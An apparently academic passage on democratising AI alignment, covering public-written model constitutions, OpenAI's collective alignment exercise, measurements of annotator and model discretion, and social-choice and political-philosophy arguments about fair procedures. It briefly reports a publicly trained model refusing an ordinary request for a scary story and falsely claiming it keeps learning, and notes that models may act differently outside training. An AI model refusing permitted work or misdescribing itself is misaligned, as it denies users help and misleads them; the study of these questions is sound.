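None of this measures how faithfully a model follows its charter. Huang and colleagues had no direct test of that, and *C3AI* (2025) said that nobody had yet investigated it for individual principles. The examples Huang and colleagues published are mixed. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the publicly trained model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to take a view. This fits the public's emphasis on facts. But when a user asked for a very scary story about death, the publicly trained model refused, while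 the other wrote one. The public constitution has one principle about choosing the "least scary" response and another about being as helpful to the user as possible. People who voted for the "least scary" principle may have been thinking of threatening behaviour by AI rather than scary fiction.

When asked whether it could learn new things, the publicly trained model replied that it was constantly learning and improving. The other model said, more accurately, that its knowledge came from training and did not change with new experiences. The first reply fits a principle that favours responses showing "learning from mistakes and improvement", but it fits badly with the principle of being as truthful as possible. The participants had approved both principles but had no say in which should take priority.

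### OpenAI asks about answers instead

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports an exercise in which about 1,000 people living in 19 countries each looked at between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four answers to each prompt, and explained their rankings. OpenAI had chosen the prompts because people might reasonably disagree about the best response. Participants did not read the Model Spec or propose rules.

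OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers by applying the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that this figure depends on how the model interpreted the Spec. A different model might have interpreted it differently. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience. Researchers and, separately, a language model used these disagreements to propose changes to the Spec.

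OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which proposals to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that its models may produce political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Participants gave substantial support to allowing more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI declined because it feared large-scale targeted persuasion. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI put off until it had done more research and product work.

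OpenAI had a serious reason for refusing tailored political content. Participants judged single conversations, and someone who sees one persuasive letter can't tell what would happen if a campaign sent a different one to each of a million voters. A better-informed public might have agreed with the company. But OpenAI did not ask participants about its final proposals, so the company alone judged that the danger outweighed their preferences. It also says that it is less likely to change rules that rank high in the Spec, which limits the public's influence on the most important rules.

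Automation can extend the use of public input, but it also moves some of the drafting to a machine. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) build constitutions from people's written reasons and general statements of values. A language model turns these texts into candidate principles, software groups similar ones, and a language model summarises the most central ones in each group. An algorithm then scores the summaries and keeps the best.

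Knowing an annotator's reasons helps because a choice between two answers can have many explanations. In one example, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and an annotator prefers the longer of two polite requests for clarification. A model given only this choice might infer that people like detail, but the annotator had found the shorter reply a little snarky. When Bell and colleagues asked people to compare constitutions, most preferred the one based on reasons and values to one inferred from choices alone.

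This could let far more people contribute than three researchers could handle by hand. But for general values, the algorithm selects the summaries closest to the centre of the whole collection, as a rough substitute for consensus. Nobody votes on the individual principles, and an unusual but important concern may be left out because it lies far from the centre.

### Who has the final word?

Developers' current charters leave the final decision with the developers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can propose changes to the Spec, and that a broad group from different departments approves the final version. Public feedback has led to many changes, but the public does not vote on them. The Spec also ranks instructions, so businesses that build on OpenAI's models and people who use the models can change many defaults, such as tone, but cannot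 override the Spec's hard rules.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is a long essay addressed mainly to the model, in which the company thanks colleagues and external reviewers for their contributions. Anthropic calls it the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and says all other training and instructions should be consistent with both its letter and its spirit. But Anthropic can rewrite the document, and as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, it does not specify who must approve a change. He thinks it is much too early to make amendments difficult, since the text is at best a second draft.

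A critique in Lawfare objects to the word "constitution". A political constitution divides power and limits what rulers may do to the people they rule, and Anthropic did not set out to write one. The objection also applies to a charter written with the public. The thousand Americans wrote rules for a chatbot but none for Anthropic, which remained free to use or ignore their list.

Even the developer has the final say only over the text, and a model may not follow it. Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals, and OpenAI says the same of its models and the Spec. OpenAI explains that training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach something else, and that it can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in a new situation.

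### When principles conflict or are silent

Even if training were perfect and the hospital adopted the public's constitution, the hospital would still have to choose among its original three replies, because three principles that passed the test for consensus favour different ones. The principle of being as truthful as possible favours giving the patient the figure. The principle of encouraging users to look to other sources favours a referral to a doctor. A third favours asking for clarification, and so perhaps asking whether the patient wants to hear a number.

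Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that whoever applies a general principle, however well drafted, must decide which facts of the case matter, how broadly to read the principle and how much it weighs against others. "Least scary" could refer to the chatbot's manner or to the news it delivers. The hospital could add a rule that it refers only to manner, but somebody would still have to judge whether a blunt statistic is frightening because of how it is put or only because of what it says.

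Buyl and colleagues tried to measure how often such judgements are necessary. They define alignment discretion as the latitude annotators, human or machine, have in applying principles. They distinguish three cases for any two answers. In a consensus, at least one principle favours one answer and none favours the other. In a conflict, two principles favour different answers. In indifference, no principle favours either answer.

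They measure how annotators use their discretion in several ways. An annotator's arbitrariness is how often they go against a consensus:

Pr(annotator picks the other answer | the principles agree on one)

The supremacy of principle c over principle d is how often the annotator sides with c when the two conflict:

Pr(annotator sides with c | c and d favour different answers)

Buyl and colleagues use these figures to estimate a priority weight for each principle, with the same curve that the Bradley-Terry model uses to score answers. If an annotator favours referring people to experts over being helpful in 70% of the cases where the two principles conflict, their weights differ by about 0.85. The last measure, discrepancy, is the share of pairs of principles that two annotators rank in opposite orders. It is 0% if their priorities are identical and about 50% if one of them orders the principles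 at random.

They applied these measures to two public datasets of human comparisons, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's hh-rlhf. Neither dataset included a full list of principles, so they used Huang and colleagues' 21 seed statements and had the language model GPT-4o judge which answer each principle favoured.

The principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of pairs. In the rest, either the principles agreed or none applied, so the share they left open is 15 to 20% plus any pairs where none applied. Razeghi cites the same study to support the claim that principles conflict or fail to apply more often than one might assume.

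The table shows how often annotators went against a consensus, and how far their priorities differed from those of the human annotators.

| | Arbitrariness, hh-rlhf | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy, hh-rlhf | Discrepancy, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Llama-3 reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3 chatbot after training | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
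| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.65% | 0.93% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

"Arbitrary" is a harsh word for the human annotators. Those who labelled hh-rlhf had never seen the 21 statements, and Anthropic had largely let them use their own intuitions about what was harmful. Some may have had good reasons that were not on the list. GPT-4o's judgements about what each principle favours could also be wrong, and its very low score mostly shows that its choices match those judgements.

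The conflict rate also depends on the list. Huang and colleagues deliberately included rival statements among their seeds, which probably produced more conflicts than a list chosen for consensus would. But the public constitution has 75 principles instead of 21, and Buyl and colleagues expect that adding principles leaves fewer questions that no principle covers but makes conflicts more common. A hospital that added principles until they covered every question would probably have more disagreements to settle.

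The discrepancy figures also suggest that even if a developer collects good human judgements about hard cases, they may not reach the finished chatbot. In the hh-rlhf dataset, the human annotators usually put rejecting cruelty, racism and conspiracy theories above being helpful, though no principle took priority in every conflict. The reward model learned most of this order. But the chatbot trained with that reward model put 71% of pairs of principles in the opposite order to the humans, about the same as the 69% before training. The models in the study date from 2024, so the figures may not hold for newer ones.

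Buyl and colleagues measured the chatbots' priorities by asking them to choose between two existing answers. Razeghi points out that this kind of test can miss what a chatbot does when it writes its own answer. If every test pair sets the figure against the referral, the results cannot show how often the chatbot would ask the patient a question first. In a long conversation, an early reply can also change what the user asks next. Razeghi proves a limit on how misleading the test can be, and the limit grows with the difference between the test's answers and the chatbot's own.

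### Judges interpret too

A defender of charters can reply that laws need interpretation too. Courts regularly decide what vague words cover and which of two rights should give way, yet few people conclude that writing laws is pointless. OpenAI likens the Spec to a constitution that also needs something like case law to deal with what its writers did not foresee. Buyl and colleagues agree that discretion is unavoidable, and quote the judge Aharon Barak's view that "society cannot attain the rule of law without a measure of discretion".

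The reply succeeds against anyone who thinks a charter is worthless unless it settles every case. Where principles agree, the charter can give clear guidance, and a published text lets outsiders notice when a chatbot departs from it. But people accept judges' discretion partly because of the institutions around it. Judges usually have to explain their decisions, treat similar cases alike and answer to higher courts, while an annotator who clicks on the better of two answers does none of this. Buyl and colleagues add that a bad reading of a law spreads slowly, through individual cases, while a model can repeat one in millions of conversations as soon as it is released.

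Reasons are probably the easiest of these to add. OpenAI's participants explained their rankings, and Razeghi wants any person or system that lets one principle override another to record why. A developer could require annotators to give a reason for every label where principles conflict, and have somebody else check a sample. This would cost more, but it would reveal whether annotators preferred the referral because it was safer or because it was shorter. The chatbot's own explanation of its reply is less useful, because it may not describe what produced the reply.

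The Spec already includes worked examples that act somewhat like precedents. In one, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should give the plan without first demanding an ethical justification. Huang and colleagues suggest that the public could judge particular cases too. The hospital might publish its decision about the frightened patient and treat it as a guide to later cases. But while a judge who departs from a precedent is expected to explain why the new case is different, a model trained on an example may extend it to the wrong cases without anyone noticing. The hospital would still have to test how the chatbot handles a patient's daughter who asks the same question.

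Allowing appeals would require the biggest change. A user can complain to a developer, and OpenAI has revised the Spec in response to public criticism. But the company wrote the rules, can amend them and trained the model, so complaining to it is not much like appealing to an independent court. A developer could set up a separate panel to hear complaints, publish its reasons and order changes to the training, though somebody would have to choose the panel's members and decide whose complaints it must hear. A patient who had not wanted to know the odds could then at least ask people outside the hospital to decide whether the chatbot should have asked before telling them.

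## Can a fair procedure justify its results without a further moral view?

Suppose the hospital sets up an outside panel, and a patient complains that the chatbot told her the odds without asking. The hospital replies that it consulted 23 people and counted their rankings fairly, by instant runoff. It claims only that the chatbot's reply came from a fair procedure, not that the reply was right. But three respectable voting rules gave three different winners, so the patient can ask why the hospital chose instant runoff. If the hospital says that people voted on the rule too, she can ask how it counted those votes.

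### Voting on how to vote

A vote on which rule to use may not settle the matter, because the winning rule can depend on how the hospital counts the votes. On the 23 ballots, asking the patient first wins under the Borda count, giving the figure wins under instant runoff, and referral to a doctor wins under ranked pairs. Suppose the 23 people judge each rule only by the chatbot reply it produces. Someone who likes the figure best, the referral second and asking third will then rank instant runoff first, ranked pairs second and the Borda count third. The ballots on the rules are therefore the same as the ballots on the replies, with each reply replaced by the rule that produces it, so whichever rule the hospital uses to count them wins.

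| Rule in use | Winner among all three rules | Rival that would beat it in a two-way vote |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Borda count | ranked pairs, 13 to 10 |
| Instant runoff | instant runoff | Borda count, 15 to 8 |
| Ranked pairs | ranked pairs | instant runoff, 12 to 11 |

A third vote on how to count the second would have the same problem, as would any further vote, so whoever picks the rule for the last vote picks the chatbot's reply.

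Whoever writes the ballot has nearly as much power. If the ballot offers only two rules, all three ways of counting amount to a majority vote, and each of the three rules would lose to one of the others. A hospital that wanted the chatbot to give the figure could start with ranked pairs, offer instant runoff as the only alternative, and truthfully report that people had chosen their own voting rule.

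### Rules that survive their own vote

Koray (2000), in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, calls a rule self-selective if a society that uses it to choose among rival rules chooses that same rule. A follow-up paper, *Self-selective social choice functions*, says that a rule that fails this test "rejects itself according to its own rationale".

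The hospital's three rules all pass when all three are on the ballot, but each fails on some shorter ballot. Koray asked which rules would pass whatever people's preferences were and whatever rival rules were available. Among rules that treat the options alike and always choose an option that everybody ranks first, only dictatorships do. A dictatorship passes because a dictator who judges rules by their results will never find one that serves her better than her own. To show that no other rule passes, Koray proves that a rule that always selects itself must satisfy the Pareto condition and independence of irrelevant alternatives, which by Arrow's theorem leaves only dictatorships.

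The follow-up paper adds a constitution that excludes inefficient rules from the ballot. Each remaining rule then has fewer rivals, which makes the test easier to pass, but somebody has to choose what the constitution excludes.

In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson study societies that have one rule for ordinary business and possibly another for changing the constitution. They call a constitution self-stable if the society would not vote to change it under its own rules, and argue that only self-stable constitutions will endure. According to *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025), they found that if a society uses the same rule for both purposes, simple majority is the only stable one. They considered only rules that count everyone's vote equally, so the result is less encouraging for democracy than it may sound.

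Gafni drops that restriction. Suppose five people decide everything by majority, and each expects that everyone, independently, is as likely to support a future motion as to oppose it. Each can then expect to get their way about 69% of the time. If only three of them had votes, each of those three could expect to get their way 75% of the time. Three is a majority of five, so they can vote to exclude the other two. Gafni proves that when people have these expectations, and anyone who is indifferent may vote either way, only a dictatorship is safe from replacement.

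Other assumptions give more hopeful results. Gafni finds that nearly any reasonable rule can survive if people share the right expectations about future votes. People may also refuse a change that benefits them now because they foresee it leading to a worse one. Still, survival seems a poor sign of justice, since dictatorships survive so easily. Anyone who rejects dictatorship because people are entitled to an equal say is relying on a moral view that did not come from the vote.

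### When people disagree about the procedure

The 23 people do not have to judge voting rules by which option wins. One of them may want the chatbot to give the figure and still think the Borda count is the right way to decide, even though that option would have lost under it.

Dietrich, in *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial*, starts from the premise that a group's own views about procedure should determine how it combines its members' answers, so a group that wants a monarchy should get one. Dietrich does not think a vote on the procedure would honour this premise, because the winning procedure might have only narrow support. A group that cannot agree on a procedure is also unlikely to agree on how to choose one, since there may be far more possible procedures than there were options in the original decision.

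Dietrich's solution is to compare the results of people's preferred procedures. Everyone submits an ordinary ballot, and together these ballots form a profile x. Each person i also names the procedure fᵢ that they judge to be right, whether or not it helps their own side. The legitimacy of an option y is

L(y) = the number of people i for whom fᵢ(x) = y

and the group chooses the option with the most legitimacy. Suppose 30 people are electing one of four candidates. Fourteen of them think the candidate with the most first places should win, eight believe in the Borda count, and eight believe in the Hare system, which is another name for instant runoff. The first rule elects candidate 1, and the other two both elect candidate 2. Candidate 2 wins by 16 to 14, although the first rule is the most popular one. A group can thus be deeply divided over procedures and still have a decision that most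 of its members' procedures support.

Dietrich proves that only this method satisfies a short list of conditions, including equal weight for everyone's view about procedure. The method works best where different procedures lead to the same result. Each of the hospital's three rules leads to a different reply, so if people named only those rules, the method would only count each rule's supporters.

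Dietrich acknowledges several other limits. People can easily cheat by naming whichever procedure helps their favourite option, although asking them before they know what they will be deciding would reduce the temptation. Few people have a considered view about voting rules, even in well-educated societies. The method can also miss a compromise. If three people's procedures recommend building two houses, one house and no house, the result is a tie, though one house looks like the natural choice. The method ignores which procedures people consider worst, and a group that wanted to use that information would have to choose among several plausible ways of doing so.

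The premise is also disputable, and Dietrich assumes it without claiming to have proved it. Someone could object that a group is not entitled to a procedure that silences women, even if most of its members favour it. Dietrich's method lets the organiser exclude unwanted procedures in advance, but then the organiser's view of procedures matters as well as the group's.

### Three kinds of procedural justice

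People accept the results of most games without having voted on the rules. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls explained when this makes sense by distinguishing three ways a procedure can relate to a just result.

In perfect procedural justice, the right result is defined independently of the procedure, and the procedure is sure to produce it. Rawls's example is dividing a cake equally. If the person who cuts it has to take the last slice, they will cut equal slices. In imperfect procedural justice there is also an independent standard, but no procedure is sure to meet it. A criminal trial should convict the defendant only if he is guilty, and even a well-run trial sometimes gets this wrong. In pure procedural justice there is no independent standard, and a result is fair only because a fair procedure produced it. If people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody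 cheats, the final distribution of money is fair, whatever it is.

The hospital's reply to the patient requires pure procedural justice. If the 23 people had voted for the chatbot to tell every patient that they will recover, and the hospital would refuse to carry out that decision, then it has a standard of honesty that does not depend on the vote. Its procedure is more like a trial than a bet, and the patient can reasonably complain that it reached the wrong result. Similarly, few manufacturers of driverless cars would program them to run over pedestrians of one race to save those of another because a fair poll favoured it.

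The car's default speed is a better candidate. If both settings are legal and reasonably safe, many people would accept whichever one their town chose and would not think the losing side had been treated unjustly. Rawls thought that much legislation works this way. Under what he called quasi-pure procedural justice, a law is just if it falls within the range that a just constitution allows and the legislature has actually passed it. A company could treat machine values similarly, by fixing some limits and letting the public choose within them. This seems sensible, but the limits reflect a view settled in advance, and the narrower they are, the less the public decides.

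The betting example also depends on the odds being fair and the gamblers having chosen to play. A child crossing the road has not agreed to take part in anything.

Rawls adds that the procedure must actually take place. One cannot take money from a rich gambler and give it to a poor one on the grounds that a fair game might have ended that way. This is a problem for machines that predict votes instead of collecting them, such as the voting system built on the Moral Machine's data. It is an even bigger problem for coherent extrapolated volition, since nobody will ever go through the imagined reflection. Designers of such systems cannot appeal to the fairness of a procedure that never took place, though they can still argue that their predictions are accurate or that the results are good.

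### Can a procedure be free of substance?

A defender of procedures might accept all this and try to keep the procedure's moral assumptions to a minimum. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought that philosophers should describe the conditions for free discussion among equals and let the participants work out what justice requires. He considered this more modest than Rawls's theory, which includes specific principles of justice.

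Rawls replied in 1995 that Habermas's view was substantive too. A discussion that treats people as equals, excludes nobody and forbids threats already embodies several values. People have reason to care about it partly because they expect it to produce just results. Rawls argued that, apart from special cases such as gambling, whether a procedure is just depends on whether its likely results are just.

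Joshua Cohen had made a related argument in *Pluralism and Proceduralism* (1994). People who disagree about justice tend to disagree about procedures too, for the same reasons. The values that support democratic procedures also support limits on what those procedures may decide. Someone who favours equal votes because people are equals already has a reason to object if the majority votes to ban a minority's religion.

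In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, Estlund argues that if fairness were the only consideration, people who want different things could flip a coin, and "nothing could be fairer". Suppose 22 of the 23 people want the chatbot to ask first and one wants it to give the figure. A coin toss between the two replies would favour nobody. If that seems a foolish way to decide, we must want something besides fairness from the procedure.

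Discussion before the vote does not solve the problem, because people could discuss the replies thoroughly and then flip a coin between all those that still had any support. If discussion matters because it helps better arguments win, as its defenders will probably say, then some arguments must be better by a standard that does not depend on the discussion, and the defence no longer relies on procedure alone. Estlund therefore interprets Cohen, who judges real deliberation by how well it matches an ideal one, as partly concerned with correct results.

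In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Jeremy Waldron gives a reason to prefer majority decision to a coin toss. People need to act together despite disagreeing about justice, and he thinks majority decision respects each person's judgement, while a coin toss ignores it. Majority decision counts each person's opinion in favour of the option they support, and gives it as much weight as it can have without outweighing anyone else's. Waldron used this argument against letting judges overrule legislatures on questions of rights. Because citizens disagree about rights in good faith, he thought they or their representatives should settle these questions by voting.

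Thomas Christiano objected, in *Waldron on Law and Disagreement* (2000), that people disagree in good faith about majority decision, just as they do about rights. If disagreement about rights is a reason to put rights to a vote, disagreement about voting seems to be a reason to put voting to some further procedure, and so on without end.

Waldron's supporters can answer that a good reason remains good even if some people reject it. Respect for each person's judgement may justify majority decision even to those who would prefer rule by judges. This answer is probably right, and it resembles Arrhenius's view that argument should settle who belongs in the electorate. But it is a moral argument, and supporters of rule by judges can likewise argue that free speech deserves protection even if some people reject it.

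Equal respect does not clearly lead to majority decision either. Estlund considers a method he calls "Queen for a Day", also known as random dictatorship, in which a voter drawn by lot makes each decision. Everyone has an equal chance of being decisive and somebody always is, whereas a single vote almost never changes the result of a large election. Estlund knows of no strong moral argument for preferring ordinary voting, unless voting makes better decisions.

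### Are large groups right about moral questions?

Estlund therefore thinks that a democratic decision is legitimate if the procedure is fair and also tends to do better than chance at finding right answers. Reasonable citizens must be able to accept the grounds for believing that it does better than chance. The procedure need not be right every time. Someone who loses a vote can accept that the law binds her and still think it mistaken, just as one can accept the authority of a court that has reached the wrong verdict.

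The most famous argument that voting finds right answers is Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right. The probability that at least 51 of them are right is

Σ C(101, k) · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to 101

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 101. The answer is about 98%. As the group grows, the probability approaches 1. This looks like a way to rescue the wise-crowd justification.

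If people are more likely to be wrong than right, the theorem implies that a majority is even more likely to be wrong. If each person has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. So anyone who uses the theorem needs to know whether people are better than chance on the question at hand. Estlund points out that someone who loses a vote can always conclude that the voters were worse than chance this time. Such a person has no firmer basis for the theorem's percentages than for their own moral judgement.

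The theorem also requires people's opinions to be independent. If all 101 people copy their opinion from one newspaper that is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 60% of the time. If they divide about evenly among three independent newspapers of the same quality, the figure rises only to about 65%. Estlund notes that people can influence one another without destroying the required independence, but thinks nobody yet understands how much influence is too much. The standard version of the theorem also assumes just two options, but the hospital has three.

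A group can do better than chance under weaker conditions. If people average 60% on six of every ten questions and 30% on the other four, their overall average is 48%, worse than a coin toss. But a group of 101 will be right on nearly all of the six, and therefore on about 59% of all questions. Estlund wants this kind of modest reliability, and he suggests some conditions that might produce it: every adult may take part, people sincerely discuss justice instead of their own advantage, they have varied backgrounds, and they are healthy and secure enough to spend time on public questions. Few surveys of chatbot users come close to meeting these conditions.

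Above all, the theorem requires that there be a correct answer. Steingrüber and Kevin Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that this is hard to reconcile with a common reason for consulting the public, that nobody can be sure whether moral facts exist or how to find them. They add that supporters of expert rule can use the theorem too. If eleven ethicists each had an 80% chance of being right, their majority would be right about 99% of the time, slightly more often than the 101 members of the public. Real ethicists may not be that good, and they may share biases because they read the same books. But one cannot show that the public is better without some way of judging which answers are correct.

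Even near-certainty that a procedure is right might not oblige people to agree with its result. Estlund imagines a deck of 1,000 cards with a moral statement on each, 999 of them true. You draw one that says physician-assisted suicide is sometimes permissible, and you have no firm view on the question. You might accept that the card is almost certainly right and still not be ready to share its judgement, because you don't see why it is true. Some people will think you should believe the card, but Estlund needs only the weaker claim that a reasonable person could refuse to. If so, telling the patient that a large group was probably right about the chatbot does not oblige her to agree.

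### The argument from coercion

One can also defend asking the public without claiming that the public is right. Steingrüber and Kevin Baum begin with what they call a justificatory gap. If we were certain how a machine ought to behave, we could justify its constraints by showing that they are correct, but we are not, because reasonable people disagree about what matters and how much. Supporters of public choice hope to fill the gap politically, by giving everyone affected a say in the constraints. This would make the constraints legitimate even though nobody can prove them right.

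The gap matters most when a machine limits what people can do. A passenger could refuse an order to slow down, but she has no such choice if her self-driving car will not go above a certain speed. An AI assistant that will not buy meat likewise imposes a standard on a user who may not share it. Steingrüber and Kevin Baum attribute any coercion here to the people who set the constraints, not to the machine, much as a husband can coerce his wife by restricting her use of her bank account.

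To show on these grounds that the public should choose a machine's values instead of experts, they argue, one has to establish four propositions:

1. Developers can coerce people through an AI system's constraints.
2. Such coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure can justify it.
4. Experts choosing the constraints could not avoid unjustified coercion.

Whether an assistant coerces its users depends on what alternatives they have. A user whose assistant refuses to buy meat can use a different assistant or go to the butcher, so they are no more coerced than the customer of a vegan supermarket. That comparison would fail if everyone had to shop through the same assistant.

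The second proposition relies on the idea that coercion is wrong unless someone can justify it. That is a moral claim, and the argument started from uncertainty about moral claims. Steingrüber and Kevin Baum see a tension here but no contradiction, because one can be surer that coercion needs a justification than that eating meat is wrong. Coercion might also be justified without a vote. Experts could use a method for acting under moral uncertainty, such as maximising expected choiceworthiness, though they would have to defend the method.

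Steingrüber and Kevin Baum's main objection to the third proposition is that democratic rules need justification themselves. To count as democratic, a vote must be free and equal, and a deliberation must be inclusive. Some of the people affected might reasonably reject these requirements, or a particular version of them. If nothing justifies the procedure, it cannot justify its results. They call this a bootstrapping problem and present it as a question for democrats to answer, not as a refutation.

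Another worry is that people with very different values will agree on too little. The constitution that a thousand Americans helped to write, for instance, gave priority to neither individual liberty nor the common good. Where people don't agree, the developer has to add guidance of its own, and those who disagree with that guidance are again subject to the developer's judgement.

Against the fourth proposition, they suggest that experts could avoid coercion by ensuring that people always have several differently aligned systems to choose from. This would help the user who wants to buy meat, but not a child crossing the road, who cannot choose how the car coming towards her is aligned, or Phan Thi Kim Phúc, who cannot choose which websites publish her photograph. Perhaps the machines do not coerce them, but then the argument from coercion gives no reason to consult them, although they have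 more at stake than most users.

Steingrüber and Kevin Baum conclude that neither experts nor the public may be enough alone, and favour combining them, with safeguards against monopolies. The public might, for example, list the considerations that bear on a decision, and experts could then add missing ones or veto some. Somebody would have to decide when the experts may veto.

### Fair principles in place of true ones

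Gabriel thinks the problem would remain even if moral uncertainty were resolved. Suppose a designer found the true moral theory and had excellent reasons to believe it. Other people would still hold different and reasonable views, and she would be unlikely to convince them all by evidence and argument. Building the theory into a powerful machine would impose it on them. Gabriel disagrees here with Steingrüber and Kevin Baum, who think certainty would be enough to justify coercion. Much depends on whether everybody could come to share that certainty. People accept that a bridge engineer may enforce a weight limit they cannot calculate themselves, but few would give a philosopher the same authority over whether they eat meat.

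Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, and considers three ways of finding them.

One approach is to look for an overlapping consensus, Rawls's term for principles that people endorse for different reasons. Human rights are a plausible example. Some people support them because they think life is sacred, and others because they think rights promote welfare. Rights against violence have wide support but leave most of a machine's decisions open. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance, but fewer people accept them.

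Another approach is to ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, would probably want people to keep some control over it, and might insist that it benefit the worst off. The veil removes one source of bias, but people's choices would also depend on how they treat risk. Suppose that giving patients the figure instead of referring them to a doctor leaves nine out of ten better off by 1 unit and the tenth worse off by 5. Someone who wants the best average result will choose the figure, while someone who worries most about being the tenth patient will choose the referral. Whoever designs the thought experiment has to say which attitude to risk is appropriate.

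The last way is to combine people's views by a formula or have them vote. Voting can show that people have actually endorsed a principle, and Gabriel thinks such endorsement may be necessary for systems that operate across a whole country or the world. But he concedes that questions about who should vote, and how, raise "the prospect of regress".

The regress does not defeat Gabriel's argument, because all three methods start from the moral assumption that people are free and equal. Someone who thinks priests should choose a machine's values will find no reason here to change their mind. Gabriel also wants a process that can cope with widespread moral error, since people in the past accepted serious injustices. That is reasonable, but recognising an error in the result of a fair process requires a standard other than the process itself.

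Gabriel and Keeling develop the approach in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), arguing that developers owe a justification to everyone an AI system affects and should align it with whatever principles come out of a fair process. Steingrüber and Kevin Baum quote their warning that aligning AI with a given moral scheme "may lead to unjust value imposition or even domination". On this view, the hospital would have to show the patient that its rule for discussing survival came from a process that was fair both to patients who want to know the odds and to those who do not. Saying that the chatbot was helpful and honest would not be enough.

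*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) examines crowdsourced judgements, reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional training. According to Steingrüber and Kevin Baum, it argues that none of these methods is genuinely democratic. Steingrüber and Kevin Baum reply that this misunderstands the purpose of the methods, which is to get values into a machine, and that any of them can be used with values chosen by experts or by the public.

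That distinction is useful but does not fully answer the criticism. Cleaning the hospital's training data alone changed which reply its chatbot favoured, so the technique helped determine the chatbot's values. Even if the public had chosen the annotators and approved the questions, it would not have chosen the result. Schuster and Kilov's criticism therefore applies wherever a technique allows such choices and nobody outside the company has a say in them.

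In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), Johannes Himmelreich questions whether more public participation is the right goal. He argues that much of AI development does not involve the kind of power that needs democratic legitimation, that participation duplicates the work of existing institutions, and that it takes time and money which some people can spare more easily than others. Participants can also overlook moral problems. He would prefer to make the agencies that already carry out collective decisions more democratic.

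In the hospital's case, this might mean that a health regulator answerable to an elected parliament sets rules for how chatbots discuss survival. The regulator could hear from doctors and patients without asking 23 strangers to rank three replies. The patient could still ask why parliament's voting rules are fair, but she probably already accepts them for the rest of medicine, and a hospital does not have to justify democracy again each time it buys software. Accepting parliament's authority is itself a moral position, though most citizens of a democracy share it. That position is less help to a company whose chatbot answers patients in a hundred countries, some without an elected parliament. The company would have to decide which governments' rules it ought to follow.

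## If the moral choices only move, is anything gained?

A company that sells one chatbot in a hundred countries has to decide whose rules to follow before it can follow any. A sceptic may reply that every way of making a decision presupposes something, just as every map of the world uses some projection. On this view, the claim that votes and surveys only move the moral choices is true but trivial, because no method could have eliminated them.

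Whether the objection works depends on how strong the claim is. The weak version is only that some normative commitment always remains. Stronger versions add that the remaining commitments are as weighty as the ones the designer avoided, or that they are harder to see.

### Three versions of the claim

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that some moral commitment remains. Gabriel, who hopes for a fair process, agrees that social choice seems unable to settle the deeper questions about standing, measurement and aggregation. The claim that some commitment remains is close to trivial, but it is still a reply to a designer who hoped to have no moral choices left.

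A moral choice that has moved is also easy to forget. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose a structured way for AI systems and institutions to represent what people value, which they think can work without imposing any particular vision of a good life. Their models would separate values such as love and responsibility from tastes, fads and addictions. They compare this to a grammar, which constrains sentences without choosing what anybody says. But a designer who classes a teenager's devotion to fashion as a fad has taken a view, if a modest one, about how to live. Edelman and colleagues notice the same problem in rival methods, such as that of economists who discard choices people made in ignorance or addiction, and who therefore need some outside judgement of what counts as either.

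Seth Baum comes closest to saying that the remaining commitments matter as much as the avoided ones. He thinks the distinction between social choice and a predetermined view "may be insignificant", depending on the details, and that designers should worry about questions such as whether future generations count. We can test this with the car's default speed. Suppose, as before, that the fast setting benefits each of 100 passengers by 1 unit and harms each of 20 roadside residents by 10. Suppose also that it harms each of 1,000 future people by 0.1, and that proxies vote for them.

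| Who counts | Designer who maximises total welfare | Equal votes |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | fast (+100) | fast, 100 to 0 |
| Passengers and residents | slow (−100 for fast) | fast, 100 to 20 |
| Passengers, residents and future people | slow (−200 for fast) | slow, 1,020 to 100 |

If only passengers count, or if everyone does, the designer and the voters choose the same speed, as Seth Baum would expect. They disagree when passengers and residents count but future people do not, because the residents stand to lose a lot but are too few to win the vote. So the choice of method sometimes matters as much as the choice of who counts.

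In other cases the remaining commitments are plainly lighter. If a family of four votes on the usual temperature in its own car, there is little doubt about who should vote, and nobody outside the car minds the result. Because this version of the claim is false in some cases, it cannot be trivial.

Kevin Baum and Slavkovik stress that the commitments become harder to see. They write that social aggregation relocates moral aggregation "often opaquely". A routine step in cleaning the hospital's training data reversed which answer won, which supports their point.

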